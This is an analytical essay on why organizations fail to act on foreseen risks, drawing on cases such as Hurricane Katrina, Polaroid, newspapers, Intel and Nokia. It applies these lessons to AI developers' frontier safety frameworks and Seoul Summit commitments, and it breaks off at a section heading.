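# Why organizations that foresee a risk still fail to act, and what that implies for AI labs

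## Foreseeing a risk, failing to act, and what AI developers have promised

Organizations sometimes suffer or cause harm from a danger that their own staff had already described in writing. Management scholars, psychologists and accident investigators have studied such cases for decades, including companies that lost their markets, a bank that collapsed, spacecraft that broke up and a chemical maker that polluted its neighbors' water. Since 2023, companies that build the most capable AI systems have published documents describing the dangers they expect from their future products and what they will do when those dangers appear. Whether they keep these commitments depends partly on pressures that have stopped other organizations from acting on what they knew.

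An organization can fail to deal with a danger in three ways. It may not see the danger. It may misjudge it, for instance by ranking it below smaller problems. Or its leaders may judge it about right and still do nothing that would prevent the harm. Better forecasting helps in the first case and better analysis in the second, but another forecast doesn't help a company whose managers already have the right one. The third failure is the hardest to explain, because neither ignorance nor error accounts for it.

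### Predictable surprises

Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins named this problem and gave some tests for it in *Predictable Surprises* (2008, first published in 2004). They define a predictable surprise as an event that catches an organization off guard even though its leaders already had all the information they needed to anticipate it. According to West's summary in *Best In Brief*, an earlier article by Bazerman and Watkins says that prevention requires recognition, prioritization and mobilization. A company can fail at any of these steps, which correspond closely to seeing, judging and acting.

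The book lists four traits of a predictable surprise. First, leaders know that a problem exists and will not solve itself. Second, people in the organization realize that it is getting worse. Third, fixing it costs a lot now and brings no immediate benefit. Fourth, people tend to keep the status quo while it still functions, and small groups that profit from the status quo work against change. *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise* (Irons, 2006) applies these traits to the 2005 flooding of New Orleans, where the first two were clearly present. In 2001 the Federal Emergency Management Agency ranked a hurricane there among the three most likely and most catastrophic disasters facing the United States. The wetlands that shielded the city were visibly washing away, and the manager of a nearby levee district estimated that the Gulf of Mexico was in effect 20 miles closer than in 1965.

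Louisiana's governor nevertheless said afterwards that nobody had predicted that the levees would fail in the way they did. This defense depends on the distinction between water coming over the top of the levees, which everyone concerned knew might happen, and the levees breaking, which emergency planners had thought about less. Irons replies that the US Army Corps of Engineers, which oversaw the levees, had known about the threat of breaches since the early 1980s.

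In *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise*, Bazerman argues that leaders can be uncertain about the particulars of a predictable disaster, so long as there is little doubt that a large one is coming. His main example is the attacks of September 11, 2001. Nobody in the US government knew that terrorists would use four airliners, or which targets they would attack. But officials knew that hijackers had tried in 1994 to crash an Air France plane into the Eiffel Tower, and they had reports describing how poorly American airports screened passengers. The standard has to be somewhat loose, because real warnings seldom include a date and a place. A looser standard covers more events, though, and a great many dangers that never materialized also prompted written warnings.

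The distinction between failing to see a risk and failing to act on it is also less clear than the definitions suggest. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Seeing what leaders miss* (2014), Bazerman described a failure of his own. The US Department of Justice had hired him as an expert witness against the tobacco industry, and shortly before he was due to testify, he felt pressure from the government side to weaken his written recommendations. The request vaguely bothered him, but he was busy and let it go. Six weeks later he read that another expert in the case had reported similar pressure, and only then did he see the request as possible witness tampering. Asked in effect whether he had failed to notice or had noticed and failed to act, he said "somewhere in the middle". Social scientists use the term "motivated blindness" for the tendency to overlook others' wrongdoing when noticing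 it would be against one's own interest. People can therefore be sincere when they say they did not know about a problem, even though their not knowing was a kind of inaction.

### Four mechanisms

When people try to explain why leaders did not act, most name only one cause. Bazerman considers this an error, because an organization that addresses one cause lets the others get worse. He and Watkins sort the barriers to action into cognitive, organizational and political ones. Four mechanisms that cut across these categories recur in the best-documented cases.

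Incentives are what people or firms gain or lose by acting. They have less reason to prevent harm that falls on others. For example, a landlord whose tenants pay the heating bills has little reason to insulate the roof. Metrics are the quantities an organization measures to make decisions, and they can leave out the risk that matters. If a delivery firm counts only parcels per hour, its data won't show that the brakes on its vans are worn. Career risk is the harm an employee expects to suffer personally for reporting bad news or delaying a project. A site foreman who finds a cracked beam the week before the opening may wait for someone else to mention it. Sunk capability means the skills, assets and business model an organization has already built, which make a different course look worse than it is. A restaurant owner who has just paid for a pizza oven will tend to doubt that the neighborhood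 wants noodles.

These are hard to separate in real cases. Bazerman describes a leading American university that renovated its buildings and passed over the products that would have been cheapest in the long run. The capital budget gave great weight to the purchase price and little to future energy bills. One could call that a bad metric, or an incentive for whoever had to stay within the construction budget. Everyone involved presumably knew that buildings use energy, yet the university turned down returns that its financial office would have been delighted to earn on the endowment.

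Individual psychology also contributes to inaction. Bazerman lists unrealistic optimism, self-serving judgments about who is to blame, heavy discounting of the future, a preference for harm by inaction over harm by action, and reluctance to pay to prevent something one has never experienced. These habits are so widespread that they cannot by themselves explain why one organization acts on a warning while another in the same position does not.

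### What hindsight does to the evidence

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from case studies written after the event. Once people know how something ended, they tend to see it as more predictable than it was, and their memories of what they believed at the time shift to match. An investigator who knows which memo was right will look for it, but the manager who received it may have had fifty others, some warning of things that never happened. After Hurricane Katrina, officials dismissed their critics as Monday morning quarterbacks, people who call the right play once the game is over. Irons answers that organizations that refuse to examine past decisions cannot learn from them. That is true, but it doesn't show how clear the warnings looked beforehand.

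Case studies of famous failures are also subject to selection bias. Few books cover companies that had equally proud managers and frightened staff but adapted in time, or companies that ignored a warning and came to no harm. If most successful firms also had frightened staff, fear would explain much less about why companies fail than it seems to.

Comparing an organization that acted with a similar one that did not partly fixes this. *Strategic inertia and renewal* (Perini, Carneiro and Miller, 2024, in Long Range Planning) compares two large consumer-goods companies in Brazil, under the pseudonyms Alpha and Beta. Both relied on direct selling, in which representatives sell to customers from a catalogue. In the 2000s and 2010s, steadier formal jobs drew representatives away from both companies, shops and cheaper rivals moved into their market, and smartphones let customers compare prices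 without a representative. Beta opened its own shops, built an online platform that included its representatives, and bought brands abroad. Alpha stayed mostly with direct selling and lost market share.

The researchers interviewed five current or former senior people from each company and read shareholder letters, annual reports and press coverage from 2009 to 2019. The interviews took place in 2020 and 2021, when everyone knew the outcome. To limit the effect of hindsight, the researchers chose people from different departments and periods, included both those who had left and those who had stayed, asked each company's people about the rival, and checked the accounts against published documents. The documents are probably the best of these precautions. For example, Alpha's 2010 letter to shareholders, written before the outcome was known, described the company's selling model and products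 as "as relevant as ever".

Alpha shows all four mechanisms. Some departments collected their full bonuses in years when the company missed its sales and profit goals. Headquarters in the United States pressed for results every quarter. One director recalled that mistakes jeopardized careers, and another executive wondered how to build a new business without cannibalizing six million sales representatives. Alpha's former chief executive in Brazil remembered the feeling as "I know what we should do", coupled with a belief that publicly listed companies do not have the patience. (Alpha's managers had also missed a good deal of what was changing, so this was partly a failure to see.)

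That explanation is incomplete, because Perini and colleagues found much the same at Beta: arrogance from past success, misaligned incentives, unspoken dissent, and worry about upsetting the representatives. Results were also getting worse at both companies. The decline led to cost-cutting at Alpha and heavier demands on the Brazilian business for cash, while at Beta it created a sense of urgency. Beta also had habits that Alpha lacked: its managers readily hired outside consultants and argued over evidence at length, and the company kept one team on short-term efficiency and another on what might set it apart in future. Beta's founders still sat on the board and helped set strategy, although they disagreed for a time about the new course.

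Two companies are too few to show which of these differences mattered. They are also imperfectly matched, because Beta made its decisions in its home country, which was also its largest market, while Alpha's Brazilian managers took orders from another country. That difference alone might explain a fair part of the contrast. Perini and colleagues warn against generalizing from their results. The comparison does show that finding fear or bad bonuses inside a failed company is not enough to explain the failure, although authors often stop there.

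### Frontier safety frameworks

One part of the hindsight problem is smaller for AI developers because they have published dated warnings. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. It sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The central idea is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt.

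For example, if a developer finds that a new model can significantly help a person with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon, the framework calls for particular safeguards, such as security strong enough to keep thieves from copying the model and filters that block this kind of help. The developer may release the model only once those safeguards are ready. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework have both contained similar thresholds. Such a rule is attractive because people write it before there is a finished model, a launch date or a competitor's announcement to weigh against it. It still leaves room for judgment, since somebody has to decide what counts as significant help.

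METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy as of December 2025. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting a model's release, and eight have conditions for halting its development. The policy of Cohere, a developer of language models, has neither kind of halting condition. The policies began as voluntary documents, but a California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

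Many AI developers' safety promises stem partly from a summit in Seoul. On May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to the same set of commitments. Under the governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, check how close its models came to them, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.

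That promise is strong, but it leaves the companies discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input, and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough. It may withhold information about how it carries out the promises if publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. The text provides no penalty. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the agreement in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany a voluntary commitment. The companies' record was uneven even on the simplest promise, to publish a framework. Ten of the original sixteen companies appear on METR's December 2025 list, although according to an earlier edition (METR, 2025), others, including IBM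 and Samsung, had published similar documents.

### Lapse, reinterpretation and revision

A company can miss a commitment of this kind in three ways. In a lapse, the company does not carry it out and nobody responsible notices. For example, the framework calls for new tests every six months, but the employee who ran them moves to another team and the deadline passes. In a reinterpretation, the company reads the commitment as not applying to the current case. It might offer a model to a few hundred selected customers, for example, and reason that this is not yet a release. In a revision, the company withdraws or rewrites the commitment, perhaps by raising a threshold that a new model is about to cross.

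A developer can let a promise lapse through ordinary disorder, and can reinterpret one without acting in bad faith. In his work on self-serving judgment, Bazerman argues that people tend to settle first on the outcome they prefer and then sincerely adjust their view of what is fair to fit it, especially when the facts are uncertain. Tests of dangerous capabilities in AI models often leave a lot uncertain, and the employees who decide what an ambiguous result means may also be the ones whose launch depends on it.

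Anyone can detect a revision by comparing two versions of a public document, but outsiders may never learn of lapses and reinterpretations, which happen mostly inside the company. According to a summary in the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), the International AI Safety Report, a review by independent experts, found that companies' implementation of their frameworks can be mixed and that the commitments are hard to verify from outside.

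Revision is the hardest of the three to judge, because the Seoul text expressly allows that companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", provided they publicly explain the changes and their reasons. Some revision is sensible in a field that moves this fast, since a threshold written in 2023 may describe a danger badly or rely on a test that no longer measures anything useful. But a company can also easily avoid a halt it would rather not make by revising the threshold that requires it. Timing is some guide, since a revision is less suspect when the company makes it long before any of its models comes near the threshold than when a finished model has just crossed it.

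## Polaroid and the newspapers: paying for new technology without changing the business

An incumbent is an established organization that a new technology or danger threatens. It can take a forecast seriously enough to spend heavily in response and still not change how it does business. Polaroid, the American company that pioneered instant photography, worked on digital imaging for two decades before it went bankrupt in 2001. In *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, Tripsas and Gavetti (2000) studied its response to the shift away from film. They published a year before the bankruptcy, so they did not know Polaroid would fail, although its digital business was already losing money.

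### A camera without film

Polaroid's senior managers believed that large, long research projects led to great products, and that great products created their own markets. The SX-70, an instant camera launched in 1972, took eight and a half years and $500 million to develop, according to Davies's MIT course lecture *Polaroid*. The managers also believed that the money in photography came from film, so Polaroid sold its cameras at or below cost and earned its profit on film packs. Experience gave them good reason to think so. Sales grew by 23 percent a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s, and when Kodak entered the instant market in 1976, Polaroid forced it out and collected $925 million in damages.

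The company also moved early into digital imaging, with a group working on it by 1981 and a microelectronics laboratory by 1986. Digital imaging took more than 40 percent of the research and development budget by 1989 and about two-thirds by 1996. In Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, Gavetti describes how the group tried in the mid-1980s to build a digital version of the classic Polaroid that would take a picture and print it on the spot. Neither the sensors nor the printing was good enough, so the group turned to a digital camera without a printer. By 1993 it had a working megapixel prototype for ordinary consumers, arguably the first of its kind, though Digitalkameramuseum's *Polaroid PDC-2000* dates the prototype to 1992. Polaroid did not announce the finished camera until March 1996, at a price of roughly $3,000 to $5,000.

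Management was one cause of the delay. A digital camera used no film, so Polaroid would have had to make all its profit on the camera itself. Suppose a family bought an instant camera at cost and then used ten packs of film a year for eight years, at a profit of $5 a pack. Polaroid would earn $400 from that family. A digital camera that earned $100 would look less profitable per customer, even if it sold well. A member of the digital group told Tripsas and Gavetti that senior executives kept asking where the film was, and why they should want a margin of 38 percent when they could get 70 percent on film.

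The executives' question made sense only if film would go on selling as long as Polaroid stayed out of digital cameras. But if other companies were going to sell those cameras anyway, Polaroid's choice was between 38 percent and nothing. Sunk capability distorts decisions in this way because managers compare the new business with the old one as it is today, instead of with what the old one will be worth after the change. The senior managers won the argument, and the digital group had to turn to a digital X-ray machine, which failed.

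The Christian Science Monitor's *Polaroid Waits for Research Payoff* reported that in 1993 Sam Yanes, Polaroid's director of corporate communications, said photography made up 95 percent of the business and would fall to "not much more than 50 percent" within a decade. Yanes expected photography to grow by no more than 3 percent a year, while imaging might grow by 9 or 10 percent. Polaroid planned to invest its photography profits in the faster-growing fields. Four years later, established products still brought in more than 90 percent of revenue, and digital imaging had lost $120 to $130 million.

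Gavetti attributes the failure to "cognitive inertia", the persistence of a mental model after the business that supported it has changed. This explains the argument over film well, but probably not the whole bankruptcy. Polaroid was a top seller of digital cameras by the late 1990s, as Imperial College London points out, so its managers did eventually release the product. Electronics companies were formidable competitors, and an expensive camera launched in 1993 might have lost money sooner. Polaroid also carried heavy debts after fighting off a takeover in the late 1980s. Its digital group argued openly with senior executives for years, so the failure was not due to silence, unlike at Nokia, where managers were afraid to report bad news.

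### Money that moves and habits that don't

Clark Gilbert described this pattern more precisely in *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005). He used interviews and documents to compare how eight newspaper organizations built online businesses and what each one spent. He then distinguished two failures that earlier writers had treated as a single problem, inertia.

Resource rigidity is a failure to change what an organization spends money on. Routine rigidity is a failure to change the processes that use the money, such as who decides what to publish, how the sales staff sell, and what counts as a good product. A publisher who refuses to pay for a website shows resource rigidity, while one who pays for a large website but fills it every night with stories from the next day's paper shows routine rigidity. Polaroid shifted its research spending early but hardly changed how it made money.

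Two psychological theories make conflicting predictions about how a newspaper would respond to a threat. Prospect theory holds that people will take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain, so a threatened publisher should spend boldly. Threat-rigidity theory holds that people and organizations under threat fall back on familiar responses. The newspapers Gilbert studied spent boldly, as prospect theory predicts, but they spent on familiar responses, as threat-rigidity theory predicts.

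At first, online news was small and unprofitable. While newspaper managers saw it only as an interesting opportunity, they favored funding projects that served their existing readers and advertisers. Then they came to believe that online rivals would take their advertising, including the classified advertisements on which newspapers depended. Preventing such a large loss justified a lot of spending, so they paid for websites that were not yet earning anything.

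The same alarm affected how they spent the money. Because the newspaper's future seemed to be at stake, its senior people took more control of the online business from the staff who ran it. They committed early to one large plan and had little patience for small experiments. They also relied on the paper's existing newsroom, sales force and name. Each choice made sense as a defense of the newspaper. The result was a well-funded website that looked like the newspaper, and few people had the time or authority to find out what else a website might be good for.

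Routines loosened at newspapers that brought in outsiders when they set up the online business and then made it a separate unit. Staff in such a unit could treat the internet as an opportunity and experiment, because they weren't responsible for defending the paper. The parent company still felt threatened, so it kept funding the unit. Gilbert (2006), in *Change in the presence of residual fit*, followed one newspaper organization over time and concluded that a single firm can hold both views at once. Both seem necessary on this account, because a parent that sees only an opportunity is unlikely to fund the unit, and a unit that shares the parent's fear will probably reproduce the newspaper online.

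Eight organizations in one industry are weak evidence for a general theory, especially since Gilbert derived the theory from them. He was also explaining how newspapers changed their routines, and those changes did not necessarily save the newspapers. American newspapers later lost most of their print advertising, and few found anything online to replace it.

### Booksellers and phone companies

König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, tested Gilbert's theory by following companies in other industries over long periods. They studied German booksellers and European mobile phone companies, according to ESCP Business School's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*. Some of the cases did not fit the theory, and FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*,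 lists the outcome as "mixed".

Gilbert argued that a sense of threat was both necessary and sufficient for an organization to fund a new technology. König and colleagues dispute both points. They argue that "threat" and "opportunity" each combine two judgments: whether managers expect to lose or gain, and how much control they believe they have over the outcome. Two booksellers may both expect to lose a third of their sales to online shops, while only one has some idea what to do about it. Both feel threatened, but they are likely to behave differently.

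In the new cases, the prospect of a loss led managers to free up money only when they felt they had moderate control over the change. Presumably those who felt helpless saw no point in spending, and those who felt fully in control saw no need to hurry. The prospect of a gain could also lead managers to free up money if they thought the change was highly relevant and strongly believed they could control it.

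The two accounts also differ on what makes routines rigid. In Gilbert's newspapers, routines became more rigid while the companies were investing in the new technology. König and colleagues found that expecting a loss while feeling little control could make companies less willing to spend, which in turn made their routines more rigid. This is plausible because a department without a budget cannot hire new people or run many experiments. They agree with Gilbert that a separate unit is valuable, and add that its staff develop their own identity and, with it, a feeling of freedom that makes the new business look like a gain they can control.

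The revised theory needs its own test because König and colleagues built it to explain cases that Gilbert's version had failed to explain. With two judgments and several levels of control, it can also fit far more outcomes than the original.

Other scholars question how rigid threatened companies are. *Old Habits Die Hard*, a review of more than four decades of threat-rigidity research, found that studies using the theory often depart from its assumptions and core arguments. *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?* argues that companies facing a new technology respond rationally, actively and innovatively, in surprising ways. This argument has some merit when a company's owners bear the whole loss. Running an old business profitably until it ends can then be a sensible choice, though an outsider could easily mistake it for paralysis. The argument is much weaker when the loss falls on other people.

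### New science, old business model

With only a few case studies, it is hard to separate technologies that are merely new from those that also upset how a company earns its money. In *Decoding the Adaptability-Rigidity Puzzle* (2015), Rahul Kapoor and Thomas Klueter tried to do so by comparing how a larger sample of established drug companies pursued monoclonal antibodies (laboratory-made proteins that bind to a chosen target in the body) and gene therapy (putting working genetic material into a patient's cells).

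Antibodies and gene therapy were both a long way from the chemistry behind ordinary pills. But drug companies know how to sell antibodies, because many patients need repeated doses. Gene therapy aims for a lasting effect from a single treatment, often in a specialized hospital, so a company that succeeds with it gives up repeat sales, much as Polaroid would have given up film sales. Kapoor and Klueter found that established companies did research in both fields, but their gene therapy research was much less likely to lead to products in development. The companies managed to fund unfamiliar science but had more trouble turning it into products that didn't suit the way they made money.

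Gene therapy was also the more dangerous of the two. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a trial, and the field was in trouble for years afterwards. Some companies no doubt held back for medical reasons, so it's hard to say how much the business model explains the difference in how companies responded to the two technologies.

### Why companies keep rewarding the old work

Even when managers know that working habits have to change, they often don't pay people to change them. Economists have mostly studied incentives, and organizational theorists have mostly studied culture and ways of thinking. Kaplan and Henderson (2005) argue in *Inertia and Incentives* that the economists' work cannot explain on its own why companies find it difficult to change incentives when their surroundings change. In their view, a company has to know what to reward, and it learns this gradually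 from experience in one line of business.

Bonus formulas only work for results a company can measure. Much skilled work is hard to measure, so companies also rely on managers to promote people who do good work, and employees trust them to recognize it. That is harder in a new business, because nobody yet has the fair idea of good work that everyone has in an established one. Suppose a newspaper in 1996 wanted to reward the editor of its website. It could have counted visitors, minutes spent reading, advertisements sold or print subscribers kept. Any of these might have been the wrong measure, and the editor would then have earned a bonus for building the wrong thing. If the newspaper had relied on judgment instead, the decision would have fallen to senior people whose experience was in print.

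Employees pay attention to whatever gets them promoted, so few of them learn much about the new business, and without that knowledge the company still can't tell what it should reward. If it does change what it rewards, people who spent twenty years doing what it asked may see the change as a broken promise and have less faith in its next promise.

Kaplan and Henderson's theory fits Polaroid fairly well, though they do not measure how often this happens. Davies quotes a description of the company as oriented toward "technical challenge". Its digital researchers produced major breakthroughs but very few products that sold. Polaroid knew how to recognize a breakthrough but had much less experience judging whether someone had built a good business without film.

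### Intel's factories move first

Intel, the chipmaker, already had a measure that favored its new business. Robert Burgelman's *Fading Memories* (1994) examines how the company left the market on which it had grown. In the early 1970s Intel's main product was DRAM, the chips that serve as a computer's working memory. Japanese manufacturers then learned to make these chips more cheaply and reliably, and Intel's share of the market fell from about 83 percent in 1974 to less than 4 percent in 1984. Its leaders still thought of Intel as a memory company, and many believed that its engineers learned to make everything else by making memory.

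Intel's factories ran on a different principle. Manufacturers make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, and a plant can process only so many wafers a month. Under a rule from Intel's early years, production planners gave this capacity to the products with the highest profit margin per wafer. Suppose that a wafer of memory chips brings in $500 more than it costs, and a wafer of microprocessors $2,000 more. The planner assigns the next free wafers to microprocessors, and nobody has to decide whether Intel should stay in the memory business. As memory prices kept falling, planners made this choice again and again. By the time Intel's leaders considered leaving the memory business, only one of the company's eight plants was making DRAMs, which brought in about 5 percent of revenue.

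Andrew Grove, then Intel's president, later recalled asking Gordon Moore, the chief executive, in 1985 what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore said he would get Intel out of memories, and Grove asked why they shouldn't do it themselves. The decision was still painful. About a third of Intel's research spending was still going to DRAMs, because the rule applied to the factories but not the laboratories. Polaroid had the reverse arrangement. Its researchers worked on the new product while the rest of the company sold the old one.

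Burgelman relied heavily on interviews with Intel executives, who by then knew that leaving the memory business had worked, and he taught at Stanford alongside Grove. Hindsight may well have made the executives' recollections neater, but it could not have changed the market shares or how Intel allocated its plants.

The rule meant that people attached to the old business no longer made the decision. This worked only because the new business already had the better margin, so planners could see the danger in the figures they were using. At Polaroid, film had a margin of 70 percent and a digital camera 38 percent, so planners following the same rule would have kept choosing film for as long as anyone was buying it.

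## Nokia: managers afraid to report bad news

Leaders who read their market correctly can still be wrong about their own company. In 2007 Nokia, the Finnish phone maker, sold about half of the world's smartphones. Its senior people knew about the iPhone roughly a year before Apple launched it, and had fairly good specifications. When a market review named touch screens as Nokia's biggest weakness, the chief executive forwarded the message to his subordinates and wrote "Please take action on this." Yet Nokia didn't release a high-end, touch-only phone to match the iPhone until October 2010, and in 2013 it gave up making phones.

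Vuori and Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, attribute much of this failure to fear. They argue that the "cognitive inertia" Gavetti saw at Polaroid can't explain the failure, because Nokia's top managers had understood what customers would want. The managers misjudged how quickly Nokia could build it.

### Inferring fear from memories

The study covers 2005 to 2010. Vuori and Huy conducted 76 interviews between November 2012 and February 2014, when everyone already knew that Nokia had lost. They interviewed top managers (including the chief executive, several times), middle managers, engineers and outside experts.

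People don't remember old feelings very reliably, so the researchers asked about particular events and had people at different levels describe them separately. They inferred fear when someone described a possible harm to themselves and little control over it, the pattern psychologists associate with fear. They also counted direct statements and physical signs as evidence of fear. One manager remembered wanting to object to an "insanely optimistic" deadline, feeling his heart race, and keeping quiet.

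Vuori and Huy then checked their account with the people it described. Of the 23 informants who saw the model, 21 agreed with it. Of the 27 they contacted again, 22 confirmed that by "fear" they had meant the emotion rather than a calm estimate of the risks. The researchers also sent a summary to 331 former managers and especially asked for disagreement. Of the 37 who replied, 34 confirmed the main findings, but this is weak support because almost nine in ten did not reply.

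Some of the evidence is from the time, including private notes that two employees wrote between 2005 and 2007 and a 2007 Finnish news article about fear driving Nokia's employees into unions. These documents are strong evidence that people were afraid, but much weaker evidence that fear ruined the phones. Fear is also a fairly comfortable explanation for everyone involved, since middle managers can say they didn't dare to speak and top managers can say nobody told them.

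### How the loop worked

The problem began with top managers' fear of competitors and investors. One manager recalled that his hair stood on end when he learned that the iPhone would run an extension of the computer software Apple had been developing for decades. Investors were a more immediate threat, because an executive who missed quarterly targets could soon lose their job. So top managers pressed for touch-screen phones as fast as possible.

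Nokia's smartphones ran on an operating system called Symbian, and top managers knew they needed a better one. They did not explain how worried they were, because they feared that admitting the need for a replacement would hurt sales and morale during the years it would take to build one. After Apple announced the iPhone, the chief executive said publicly that nothing so far required Nokia to change its thinking.

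Middle managers therefore felt the pressure without knowing why. Many thought the iPhone was a bad phone because it lacked 3G, the faster mobile data standard of the day, and Nokia's own sales still looked excellent. They feared their superiors rather than the competition. The chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, had a reputation for shouting at people in front of colleagues. Another executive once pounded a table so hard that fruit flew off it. Nokia also reorganized often, and some employees had to reapply for their jobs. Few other employers in Finland could offer them comparable jobs.

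So middle managers promised dates they privately doubted, and later hid the delays. One described a supervisor telling staff to move the data points on a chart before executives saw it. Another said his unit kept quiet about a delay because it expected a different unit to slip first, which would let it ask for six more weeks without taking the blame. A software manager who refused impossible requests found that someone else always agreed to them, and top managers cut his responsibilities.

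Top managers then based their plans on these reports. According to one of them, phones came out a year or two late, but people always said they were a month or two away. Managers are unlikely to start a six-month repair on a product they expect to be ready in eight weeks. As executives kept pressing for speed, programmers took more shortcuts, which gave middle managers more to hide.

Managers' fear of reporting bad news hurt Symbian, Nokia's phone operating system. Nokia ran 40 to 50 phone projects a year, and the project teams asked the Symbian programmers for changes to suit their own models. The programmers added these changes to an old design that they never had time to modernize. With accurate reports, executives might have seen that they could have this many new models or a modern operating system, but not both. Instead they kept ordering models. In June 2009 Nokia launched the N97,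 which it had promoted as its answer to the iPhone. One top manager called it a "total fiasco" and said anyone who used it could see that it did not work, but another said the trouble came as a surprise.

Fear of the boss alone does not explain what happened at Nokia. Steve Jobs frightened people at Apple too, as Vuori and Huy acknowledge. They suggest that his staff could not mislead him about the iPhone because he worked on it so closely, whereas nobody in Nokia's top team had real software expertise. This is a sensible suggestion, because an executive who can see what a prototype lacks depends less on subordinates to report problems. However, Vuori and Huy did not study Apple in the same depth as Nokia.

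A few people at Nokia were brave enough to speak up. One software leader, who had earned millions of euros in more than 15 years at the company, confronted top managers directly, and they sidelined him. His wealth gave him the freedom to speak, whereas former OpenAI employees once risked losing their equity under their exit agreements if they criticized the company.

### Would honest reports have saved the phones?

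In an article republished on the website Paul Writer, Vuori and Huy reject three common explanations for Nokia's fall: that its technology was inferior to Apple's, that it was complacent, and that its leaders did not see the iPhone coming. The third is clearly wrong, but the first is much harder to dismiss.

Even if every manager at Nokia had told the truth, the company would still have had an outdated operating system, Symbian, and a new kind of competition. Developers prefer to write apps for phones that many people own, and buyers prefer phones with the apps they want, so a platform that gets ahead tends to stay ahead. Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, and Google opened one that October for Android, its operating system for other companies' phones. Nokia would have had to replace Symbian and win over developers at the same time.

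Other established phone makers did even worse. Between 2007 and 2010, Nokia's share of all mobile phones fell from 38 to 29 percent, while Motorola's fell from 14 to 2 percent and Sony Ericsson's from 9 to 3 percent. Unless managers at all three companies were similarly afraid, something in the market was hurting them. Samsung, which adopted Android, was the exception.

Nokia also made at least one large mistake that did not depend on anyone hiding bad news. In 2011, under a new chief executive, it chose Microsoft's Windows as the operating system for its smartphones. *Strategic decision-making at platform transitions* found that executives focused too narrowly on how well Nokia could compete within the new platform and thought too little about the platform itself. Emotion played some part, since they ended up favoring the option that felt more attractive. Aalto University's *Five things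 leaders should know about the power of emotions* describes related work by Vuori and Michael Tushman of Harvard Business School, who argue that upheaval in an industry causes anxiety that can mislead managers.

The rival explanation is probably right about the years after 2010. It is less convincing for 2005 to 2008, when Nokia had plenty of money, half the smartphone market and early warning of the iPhone. Samsung released its first Android phone in June 2009, so Nokia could have used Android too. Nokia's executives preferred to keep their own software because they hoped it would protect their profits, and they held to that plan while believing the software was nearly ready. With accurate reports, they would have known it wasn't, but they would still have wanted to protect their profits. Nokia would most likely have gained a year or two, and one case can't show whether that would have been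 enough. Vuori and Huy do not claim that fear was the only cause.

### A board that asked for bad news

Discussion at the top of Nokia later became more open, while its phone business was still failing. *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions during Strategy Making* (Vuori and Huy, 2022) compares 2007–2010 with 2012–2013. It draws on 121 interviews, most of which the earlier study also used, so the two papers are not independent.

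In the first period, top managers avoided questioning the Symbian strategy partly because they dreaded laying off thousands of engineers. The board made it easy to avoid the subject. A leading member controlled discussion with a gavel, and one top manager described the strategy presentations as "razzle-dazzle" with too few facts and figures. Another top manager said influential directors had told staff not to touch an iPhone or even mention it in the building.

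Risto Siilasmaa became chairman in 2012, when the Windows phones were missing their sales targets. The board adopted written rules for its discussions, including one to assume "the best of intentions in the actions of others". When someone became aggressive, Siilasmaa spoke to that person privately, and one director then apologized to a top manager in front of everyone. Presentations to the board began to include a slide called "What keeps me up at night", on which the chief executive had to list his main worries, so he no longer needed to decide whether to raise a problem.

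The board also insisted on seeing several options, including ones that nobody liked. When tired executives wanted to drop the weaker options, the board told them to keep working. Consultants and bankers, who were less attached to phones, did much of the analysis, and sometimes two firms examined the same option. Nokia negotiated with possible partners and started making phones with some of them, which gave executives a much more concrete idea of what each choice would involve.

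This work showed that the phone business, which executives had considered Nokia's most valuable, was losing money and had a negative value. They looked at selling Nokia's other businesses to pay for a move to Android and concluded that the move had almost no chance of succeeding. The most promising business turned out to be mobile network equipment, which the board had been trying to get rid of for seven years. Nokia sold its phone business to Microsoft for $7.2 billion and paid $2.2 billion for full ownership of Nokia Siemens Networks, its joint venture with the German company Siemens. Nokia's market value rose from about $6 billion in June 2012 to $25 billion in December 2013.

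These results support both explanations of the earlier failure. Even with open discussion, Nokia did not find a way to save the phones, which the rival explanation would predict, at least by 2012. But the discussion did help Nokia's leaders accept a plan they had initially disliked, while the company still had something to sell.

But other things had changed by 2012 besides the board's habits. The figures were so bad that they were hard to dispute, the chief executive was new, and several people had learned from the first failure. The second study also deals mainly with what top managers told the board. It doesn't show that middle managers became less afraid to tell top managers about late software, which was the communication the loop had damaged.

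The board had the advantage of formal power over the executives. Vuori and Huy contrast this with an earlier case at another company, where an outside facilitator presented unwelcome scenarios to a chief executive. The chief executive became defensive, the facilitator had little power over him, and the exercise failed.

### Do people who feel safe report more problems?

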